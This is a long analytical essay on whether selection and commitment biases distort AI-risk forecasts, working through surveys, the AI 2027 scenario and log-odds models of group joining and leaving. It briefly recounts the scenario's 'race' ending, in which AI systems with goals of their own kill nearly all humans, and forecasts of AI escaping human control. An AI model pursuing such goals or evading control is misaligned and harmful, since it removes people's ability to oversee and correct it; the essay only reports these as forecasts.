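# Selection and Commitment Biases in the Forecasts of AI-Risk Communities

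## The forecasters, their forecasts and the two suspected biases

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from company executives, academic surveys, prediction markets and independent researchers. Many of the best-known ones come from people who also work to prevent an AI catastrophe, a term that covers mass death, human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. In November 2026, for instance, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. The post also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development.

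Forecasters who also campaign invite suspicion of two biases. Selection bias may arise because people join a group that warns of catastrophe when they already expect one. Commitment bias may arise because members who have warned for years find it hard to withdraw the warning. Either bias could make a forecast wrong without anyone lying, and either could also affect sceptics of AI risk.

### Who makes up the AI-risk community

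The AI-risk community consists of the people and organizations whose work or social ties centre on preventing AI catastrophe. Its oldest part grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, and LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that he started in 2009. Effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good, later took up AI risk as one of its main causes. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours came out of that movement. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community's core ideas to effective altruism and to the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It describes four channels through which the ideas develop and spread: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasting,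 research papers and prize competitions. Forecasting therefore helps spread the community's outlook as well as test it.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the November 2026 forecast, draws on most of these circles. Its best-known work is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, the American research institute. Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI, Romeo Dean came from an AI policy fellowship, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, also lists Jonas Vollmer, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

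The community also includes safety staff at the AI companies, but not every employee who expects rapid progress. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect something like his scenario, while others there disagree. Safety researchers also disagree with one another. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction in testable form and gave it about a 6 percent chance. Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, commented on the draft.

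Outsiders distrust the community's forecasts for several different reasons. Some concern its isolation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses. Other reasons concern the community's past. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses Yudkowsky's circle of incubating salvation stories and abusive experiments, and asks why the public should now trust its alumni on AI. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, revives "TESCREAL", a label that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023 for a family of technological philosophies ranging from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism.

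Other critics question the motives behind the extinction story. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed it. The technology critic Paris Marx holds that such stories hype the companies' products and draw attention away from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the audience at a talk by Marx laughed when he asked why activists against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other. Wennerberg himself takes the researchers to be sincere and thinks people don't take them more seriously in large part because of how they talk. They either mention a chance that everyone dies as a casual aside or bury it under paragraphs of qualifications.

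None of this settles whether a forecast is accurate, since a community with an ugly history can still read a trend correctly. Isolation matters more because it is a specific way a group's average opinion could drift from the evidence.

### Selection bias and commitment bias

Selection bias is a shift in a group's average forecast that comes from who enters, stays, answers or gets heard, and not from evidence. For example, if passengers at an airport gate were asked how likely a plane is to crash, their average answer would be lower than the whole population's, because the people most afraid of flying would have stayed at home. This difference would arise even if the passengers answered honestly and knew no more about aircraft than the people who avoid flying.

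The direction of selection bias depends on who is selected. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project drew on a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought selection had made these figures too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

Lifland once applied the idea to his own community. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive by 2060, partly because he thought people in AI and AI safety were "selected for short timelines". A year later he conceded that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, and by April 2025 he had moved the date to 2031. He and his colleagues published this history of his forecasts in January 2026, in the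 AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He may well have been right about the selection, but a group selected for short timelines can still be closer to the truth than the public, and someone who discounts its views too heavily will expect AGI too late.

Commitment bias is a reluctance to revise a forecast because of what the forecaster has already staked on it. For example, a man who expects house prices to collapse sells his home, rents a flat and tells his relatives to do the same. Two years later, prices have risen. To change his mind, he would have to admit an expensive mistake to the people he advised, so he decides that the crash has only been delayed.

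Members of the AI-risk community have stakes of this kind. Kokotajlo broke publicly with OpenAI in 2024. The AI Futures Project lists his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, until 2040. A stake creates an opportunity for bias, but the bias itself would have to show up in the revisions, as changes that are too late, too small or only in the comfortable direction. In their August 2026 update, the forecasters acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing numbers for their model, and wrote that they had tried not to look at the results as they chose. The AI Futures Project also invites bets against its forecasts and offers $2,500 for a good rival scenario. These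 offers make it easier to voice disagreement, but they don't ensure that anyone will listen to it.

The two biases need different tests. Selection affects the makeup of a group, so a test has to compare members with otherwise similar people outside the group. Commitment affects one person over time, so testing for it requires dated forecasts from the same person before and after a piece of news.

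If staff at AI companies expect faster progress than the public does, they may know something the public does not (expertise), or the companies may attract people who already expected fast progress (selection). Both are probably true to some degree. The record on resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions whose answers are now known, helps to separate them, because expertise should make errors smaller, while selection should produce repeated errors in the same direction.

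A third possibility is dishonesty, which is often what people mean when they talk of hype. A biased forecaster believes the number he publishes, while a dishonest one does not. Evidence of dishonesty would be a gap between a forecaster's public statements and his private bets, savings or plans.

People inside and outside the community also share ordinary errors, which community membership cannot explain. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Benjamin Todd,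 who belongs to the AI-risk community as a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7 percent.

### Sorting a forecast before judging it

Before anyone can call a forecast wrong, they need to know what kind it was, and the most important division is between forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a date, such as a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A harm forecast predicts damage from AI, anywhere from a single incident to human extinction. Wennerberg quotes two harm forecasts from 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year AI with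 the wrong goals would stop his readers from living normally. Shlegeris's event includes death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war, so it is far wider than Hubinger's and the two figures are not estimates of the same thing.

Forecasters can also change their capability dates without changing their forecasts of harm. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reader asked how the authors' "p(doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe, had changed. One of them answered that he did not follow it closely, and that bad news about governance and good news about the technical work had roughly cancelled out.

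Some forecasters give a date and others a probability. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level, and a single year is one point on it. Converting between dates and probabilities takes guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. When Lifland reconstructed the record years later, he could only suggest that this "maybe" meant even odds by about 2070.

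When a forecaster does name a year, it may be the most likely single year (the mode) or the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent (the median), and the two can be far apart. Suppose someone gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 12 percent to 2029 and 10 percent to 2030, and spreads the remaining 43 percent thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, even though this person sees an 80 percent chance that the event will not happen that year. The median is 2030, when the total rises from 47 to 57 percent. AI timelines tend to have this lopsided shape because an event cannot arrive earlier than today but can be decades late. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one researcher there, describes the same pattern on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Both had a mode around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

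The November 2026 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments impose one, the forecast no longer applies, and nobody can score it as right or wrong. This condition is reasonable, since a prediction about technology need not also predict politics, but it works only if the forecaster says in advance how much slowing would count. Otherwise almost any delay could serve as an excuse. The AI Futures Project has an unusual difficulty because it campaigns for the slowdown that would void its forecast. It was also late to settle how its forecasts treated non-technical delays. Until August 2026, its supplementary materials implied an allowance for them, while some of the authors were assuming none.

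Last, a text about the future may be a scenario, a prediction or a proposal. A scenario describes one path in detail, and each added detail makes the whole path less likely. A story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true in full. Choosing the most likely next step every time also does not lead to the most likely future. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance each month. A writer who picks the likelier option each month will always leave the event out, even though the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. The MIRI essay added that most surprises slow large projects down more than lucky breaks speed them up, so stories without surprises tend to show events happening too soon.

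### Calibration, the Brier score and log-odds

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 10 percent to each of 50 events, about 5 of them should occur. If 15 occur, she has been underestimating, because events she called 10 percent likely happened 30 percent of the time. A single event cannot show this, since an event she correctly judged 10 percent likely may still happen.

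The Brier score rates a single forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Todd's 7 percent on the mathematics problem scores (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. If December 2027 had passed without a solution, he would have scored (0.07 − 0)² ≈ 0.005. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. An average over many questions is more informative than any single score, and comparisons are fair only when the forecasters answered the same questions at about the same time.

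Log-odds are useful for thinking about bias because biases and evidence add up on that scale. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50 percent becomes 0, smaller probabilities become negative and larger ones positive. If the evidence supports a 5 percent chance of some disaster, which is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and selection has shifted a group's average upward by 1, the group will report −1.94, or 12.5 percent. The same shift raises an even chance to 73 percent, so a bias of the same size adds 7.5 percentage points in the first case and 23 in the second. Anyone who knew the size of the shift could subtract it, but that size is hard to find.

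### Sorting "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, tells a story in dated episodes about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding early in 2027 and improve themselves to superintelligence within about a year. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the developers keep going, and in 2030 AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company changes course and the American AI systems turn out to be safe.

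| Sorting question | *AI 2027* in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capability or harm? | Both. Superhuman AI in 2027 is a capability forecast; the deaths in 2030 are a harm forecast, in one ending only |
| Date or probability? | Dates in the story, numerical forecasts in a side panel and appendices |
| Median or most likely year? | 2027 was the most likely year; the medians for AGI were 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland), according to the AI Futures Project |
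| Conditional? | Unclear until the authors settled the point in August 2026 |
| Scenario or prediction? | A scenario whose stated goal was "predictive accuracy", by Kokotajlo and colleagues |

The title's year, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began in January 2024. By February 2025 his median had slipped to 2028, but 2027 was still his most likely year, and moving the whole story by a year would have required a great deal of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten acknowledged this on launch day, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means about a one in five chance of events moving that fast or faster. Commitment bias concerns the forecast, and Kokotajlo's forecast moved even though the work already put into the draft kept the title at 2027.

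On December 31, 2025 the group released a new model with later dates, and several newspapers took this for a retreat. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It compared the old date of 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, although it did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* made much the same comparison. The business magazine Inc went furthest, reporting in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, although nobody dies on that date in either ending.

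In their clarification of January 2026, the authors identified three kinds of mistake. Some articles implied that the team had been confident of 2027. Some compared the old mode with the new model's output at its median settings, which is a different statistic. Others presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default settings were Lifland's. A like-for-like comparison uses the medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of roughly three and a half. The forecasters had therefore moved their dates, but by about half as much as a reader would infer from comparing 2027 with 2034. The authors wrote to the publications, and one replied, denying any error.

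They acknowledged that they were partly to blame, because they had not displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently. The scenario's front page did not explain that 2027 was the mode until November 2025, seven months after publication. The MIRI essay had predicted that people would later consider the scenario too fast, and expressed a wish that the authors had warned of this more visibly.

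One fair objection to putting the modal year in the title of AI 2027 is that the forecasters will look prescient if superhuman AI arrives that year, and can point to their medians if it does not. They should therefore be scored on the probabilities they wrote down beforehand, not on the title. By that standard, the verdict of January 2026 was premature, since 2027 had not begun. Progress has since run at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace by the forecasters' own grading, and by November 2026 they had moved their dates forward again.

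### The two questions

Do the people who warn of AI catastrophe overestimate the near-term risk? The answer may differ between forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm, and it depends on how others did on the same questions. When these forecasters are wrong, do they revise promptly in whichever direction the evidence points, or only as far as their commitments allow?

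## Estimating how much selection shifts a community's forecasts

Selection can affect a community's forecasts at five points: who joins, who later leaves, which remaining members answer surveys, which arguments members search hardest for, and which forecasts the press repeats most.

### Who joins

The standard argument about joining concerns forecasts of capability and comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Katja Grace leads. According to its *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. People who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. Experts should therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if given the same knowledge.

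"Optimism" here means expecting AI to arrive early, whether or not it turns out well. Members of the AI-risk community tend to be optimistic in this sense but pessimistic about the consequences, so joining the community could separately raise their forecasts of capability and of harm.

In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts looked for the effect in public predictions that MIRI had collected. For statements made since 2000, it gives the median year in which each group thought human-level AI would become more likely than not.

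| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Grace (2015) reported in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that AGI researchers predicted AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, and that about 85 percent of them gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The data are thin, with only 41 statements spread over at least 12 years, and a colleague sorted the speakers into groups quickly, mostly from his own knowledge of the field.

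Grace considered three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. They may know something from their work that others will learn later. Or optimists may have been more likely to enter the field. She tried to distinguish these explanations by the shape of each group's predictions. Overconfidence about one's own project might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, selection would make the AGI researchers' predictions resemble the earliest ones from AI researchers, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. The data roughly fitted all three patterns.

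AI Impacts also conceded that expertise was hard to rule out as an explanation for the two-decade gap. But it could think of several reasons why the AGI researchers' forecasts would be too early and few why they would be too late, so it judged that selection bias accounted for at most the whole gap.

The rest of the field has since moved towards the early group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which the researchers gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. One would expect this shift if the early group had known something the others didn't, but also if it had made a lucky guess.

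A similar gap exists today between companies and universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading AI companies. Either expertise or selection could explain the gap, since company staff see unreleased models but also chose to work there. Little new evidence for the selection argument has appeared since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, cites AI Impacts when it warns that surveys may over-represent optimists.

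### How large the joining effect could be

Suppose everyone has seen the same evidence, and it supports a 2 percent chance of some catastrophe. People still differ in temperament, so their log-odds form a normal (bell-shaped) curve around that value, with standard deviation s. Now suppose the most worried tenth of the population joins a group.

On a standard normal curve, the top 10 percent lies above c = 1.2816. The average of the values above c is φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), where φ(c) is the height of the curve at c and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of people above c. The formula holds because the area under z·φ(z) from c upwards equals φ(c). Since φ(1.2816) = 0.1755, the average is 0.1755/0.10 = 1.755, so the group's average log-odds are 1.755s higher than the population's.

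A probability of 2 percent is ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.892 in log-odds. If s = 1, the shift is 1.755, which raises the log-odds to −2.137, or a probability of 10.6 percent. The group therefore reports a risk about five times as high as the evidence supports, even though every member is honest.

This overstates the effect, since people also join groups because of friends, jobs and where they live. If the tendency to join correlates with temperament at only 0.5, the shift halves to 0.878 and the group reports 4.7 percent. The table shows other cases, all with s = 1 and an unselected forecast of 2 percent.

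| Share of people who join | Joining depends only on temperament | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Top 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Top 1% | 22.7% | 7.2% |
| Top 0.1% | 37.2% | 9.9% |

With s = 2 and the top tenth joining on temperament alone, a forecast of 2 percent would become 41 percent. Nobody knows the true value of s, but the survey by Grace and colleagues allows a crude check on its size. In that survey, 58 percent of the researchers gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at least a 5 percent chance, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent. A normal curve through those two points has a standard deviation of about 1.5 in log-odds. That figure covers every source of disagreement, including differences in knowledge, careless answers and different readings of the question. If temperament accounted for half of the variance, which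 is a guess, s would be about 1.

The calculation also treats everything that makes people join as irrelevant to the truth. People who join because they heard a sound argument before others did also raise the group's average, but that part of the shift is not bias.

Audience polls from a March 2026 lecture offer rare data on people who might join an AI-risk community. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people before and after a public talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker, Nate Soares, is the president of MIRI and co-wrote both the book and the study. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both polls gave a median probability of about 50 percent to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent.

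The gap is 2.9 in log-odds, but selection is only one cause. The Harvard question asked for forecasts assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, it offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two sets of forecasts. Attendees who knew little about the subject arrived with roughly the same forecasts as those who knew a lot, which is more telling than the gap. If studying the subject had produced the high forecasts, the newcomers should have started lower. It looks as though the people who chose to come were those who already found the danger plausible.

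The talk then raised the newcomers' forecasts further. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60 percent raised their forecasts and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their forecasts and two lowered them. Some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. A group that recruits through such events would take in people whose forecasts start high and rise further in their first hour.

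### The winner's curse in choosing a cause

Some people come to AI risk by comparing causes, as effective altruists do, and a careful comparison can mislead them even if they have no prior inclination to worry. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. When companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one that overestimates the size most tends to bid highest and win.

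The same thing happens to someone who chooses among charities. Suppose she compares ten equally important causes, estimates the importance of each with some random error, and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the largest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so she has probably overestimated the cause she chose. The problem is worse when some causes are much harder to estimate than others. The effect of malaria nets is fairly well known and that of AI safety research is not, so AI safety research is more likely to be ranked first by mistake.

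A person can correct for the curse by moving each estimate part of the way towards the average for all causes, with the most uncertain estimates moving furthest. If real differences between causes are as large as the errors, the right correction is half the distance. It is unclear how many members of the community do this, or how far they move their estimates. One could distinguish the curse from temperament by asking the same person for a fresh estimate based on new information. A random error should mostly disappear from the second estimate, while a worried temperament will raise that estimate too.

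### Who leaves

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that when a group meets a disappointment or drifts towards an extreme, its moderates leave first. The remaining group then becomes more extreme, because the moderates had also been the people who argued with the zealots. He called this "evaporative cooling", after the way physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

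For example, a community might have 100 members, of whom 30 put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, 40 at 20 percent and 30 at 50 percent. The average is 24.5 percent. If 20 of the least worried members leave, the average rises to 29.4 percent. If 20 of the middle group then leave because they find the remaining members too pessimistic, it rises to 32.5 percent, even though no one has changed their forecast.

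Evaporative cooling is a hypothesis about the AI-risk community, and its original support has weakened. Yudkowsky relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a flying-saucer group, and later research has called that study into question. Testing the hypothesis would require former members' forecasts, recorded before they left. People also leave for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, such as money or exhaustion, and some of the most worried may leave because they have lost hope.

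Employees who worry about AI risk sometimes leave AI companies. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Each such departure leaves the company's remaining staff a little less worried on average and adds a worried voice outside. This selection is far from complete, since other people working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to Coxon by voicing the same fear.

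### Who answers surveys

Surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem of who joins the AI-risk community by asking a wider profession, but most researchers don't reply. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. If worried researchers replied more often, the survey's median of 5 percent for human extinction or a similar disaster would be higher than the profession's.

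To try to prevent this, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and gave respondents $50 or an equivalent reward. They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. People in Asia were also less likely to answer. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest and gave a median probability of extinction of 10 percent, so fuller participation from Asia would have made the results more alarming.

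In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method with several more arguments. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many respondents could have been AI safety enthusiasts. In 2022 the team also sent invitations under different logos, including MIRI's, and the response rates barely differed. Most importantly, respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median of 5 percent, so removing everyone with a strong interest would not change the headline figure.

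That last check is persuasive about enthusiasts, but less so about people who don't respond because they find the whole question foolish. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58 percent of respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more. If only 48 percent of non-respondents would have done so, which is not a large difference, the median for the whole profession would fall below 5 percent. It might not fall far, though, and it would still be true that many AI researchers take the danger seriously.

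Some people do refuse to take surveys because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" view. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. The article also noted that the survey received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism. Dietterich's complaint is partly about wording, which could distort answers even from a representative sample, but his refusal is also an example of selection.

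Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suggested that the survey would attract junior people who get less email. Invitees with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average invitee, but this made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with that many citations, 59 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48 percent, among respondents with 20 years or more in their field. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, a gap that a larger sample from the same six venues would not fix.

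Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it, a gap of 0.63 in log-odds. They note that thinking should improve a forecast, but that worried people also think more. The paper's appendix shows a much larger difference, which is best ignored because the paper's figures conflict. There, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10 percent, but another table gives the same kind of respondent a median of 5 percent, which means that at least half answered 5 percent or less.

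The next edition, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This time the invitation included a link for explaining a decision to decline. AI Impacts sent tens of thousands of invitations and received 12 explanations. Two mentioned the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down, but 12 volunteers can't represent everyone who declined.

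*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013, followed up with its non-respondents more directly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had written back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average of their group. This is mildly reassuring, but the opinions of the 25 who still refused matter most here.

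Expert panels filter people more strictly, because the organizers decide who counts as an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's replies. Its 272 participants needed either two years of work on AI risk or three substantial publications, and 98.9 percent had the two years. These requirements are sensible for ranking risks against each other but less suitable for estimating the size of the risk, since someone who examined AI risk for a month, thought it small and went back to other work would rarely qualify.

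### Which arguments people develop

Even a forecaster with no leaning depends on the arguments that other people have found. In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued that capable people have spent years looking for reasons to fear AI, while no community has put the same effort into looking for reasons not to. A newcomer who weighs everything she reads fairly will therefore end up too worried, just as a reader in a library of Christian apologetics might come away too confident in Christianity. Sempere gave this consideration a great deal of weight.

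Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the same discussion that it carried much less. He thought effective altruists and members of the LessWrong circle look for flaws in their own arguments far more than apologists do. He also thought the imbalance mattered less because the field was no longer new. Even if ten times as much effort went into finding new reasons for worry, he reasoned, it would be going into the thousandth argument rather than the tenth, and few large considerations would be left to find.

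Bensinger's second point is right about diminishing returns, but how much they reduce the imbalance depends on how many of its good arguments the smaller side has already found. Suppose that one unit of effort finds a tenth of the good arguments on one side. Ten units then find about 65 percent, and the imbalance is severe. If one unit already finds nine-tenths, ten units find practically all of them and the imbalance nearly disappears. Bensinger described the search for counter-arguments as shallower, the kind of effort people make to win an office debate or write an editorial, which suggests that the sceptical side was still some way short of nine-tenths. New kinds of AI also lead to new arguments, so part of the search starts again each time.

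Members of the community have written or funded some of the opposing arguments. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction from AI, and the AI Futures Project pays for rival scenarios. An outsider could measure the imbalance between the two sides' arguments more directly by paying equally able teams to build the best case for each side, then testing how much new readers change their forecasts.

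Sempere and Bensinger also disagreed about social pressure. Sempere found it suspicious that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, so often raises people's estimates of the risk. Bensinger granted some pressure but thought the wider culture exerts more pressure in the other direction, since the idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction and people need time and company to take it seriously. Each could be right about different people. A rise after moving could reflect learning, conformity, or the fact that people who already take AI risk seriously are the ones who move.

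### Which forecasts get repeated

The public mostly sees the forecasts that people choose to publish and others pass on, and rarely sees a community's average forecast. Grace noted in 2015 that people who volunteer public predictions have shorter timelines than people surveyed more randomly.

Alarming numbers also spread more widely. In September 2026, Coxon's post reached 24.1 million views within two days. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put an Anthropic safety researcher's ten-year forecast in its headline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These are real opinions of informed people, but someone who reads only such reports will misjudge what the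 average researcher thinks.

Selective quotation can make a community's average forecast look much higher than it is. Suppose that, of 100 forecasters, 50 put a risk at 2 percent, 40 at 10 percent and 10 at 50 percent, for an average of 10 percent. If a forecaster's chance of being quoted in the news is proportional to their forecast, someone who says 50 percent appears five times as often as someone who says 10 percent. The average forecast in the news is then 29 percent.

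Repeated public statements can also understate worry. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, whether publicity overstates or understates a community's worry depends on whose statements one collects. An anonymous survey avoids this problem by counting every answer once, which is a good reason to accept its low response rate.

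### Selection among sceptics

Selection also affects groups with low forecasts of harm. When a general forecaster who becomes alarmed about AI leaves to work on AI safety, the remaining forecasters are less alarmed on average. A researcher who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may decide not to build it. Kestin and Soares accept that selection could bias AI researchers' estimates, and mention career choice as one reason the estimates might be too low.

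By the same calculation, if the most worried tenth of a population leaves, the average of the remaining nine-tenths falls by 0.1 × 1.755s/0.9, or 0.195s, because the average across both groups is unchanged. With s = 1, an average forecast of 2 percent in the whole population becomes 1.65 percent in the group that stays and 10.6 percent in the group that leaves. AI Impacts similarly argued that, in forecasts of dates, most of the bias should be in the smaller, selected group.

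This limits what the objection can explain. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions) gave a median probability of 0.38 percent to human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. The difference is 2.1 in log-odds. If s = 1, departures alone could produce this difference only if about 95 percent of the original superforecasters had left for AI safety, starting with the most worried, which did not happen.

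Superforecasters may also be selected, though, for expecting little change. They earned the title on questions where dramatic change within a few months is rare, so the scoring favors people who expect things to stay much the same. This habit could make their AI forecasts less accurate, even if nobody leaves the group.

The full shift also applies to prominent critics of AI risk, who are a small group too. If they come from the least worried tenth of the population, a forecast that would be 2 percent without selection falls to 0.35 percent. Someone who discounts the AI-risk community's forecasts because of selection should therefore discount these critics' forecasts by a comparable amount.

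### Tests that would separate selection from expertise

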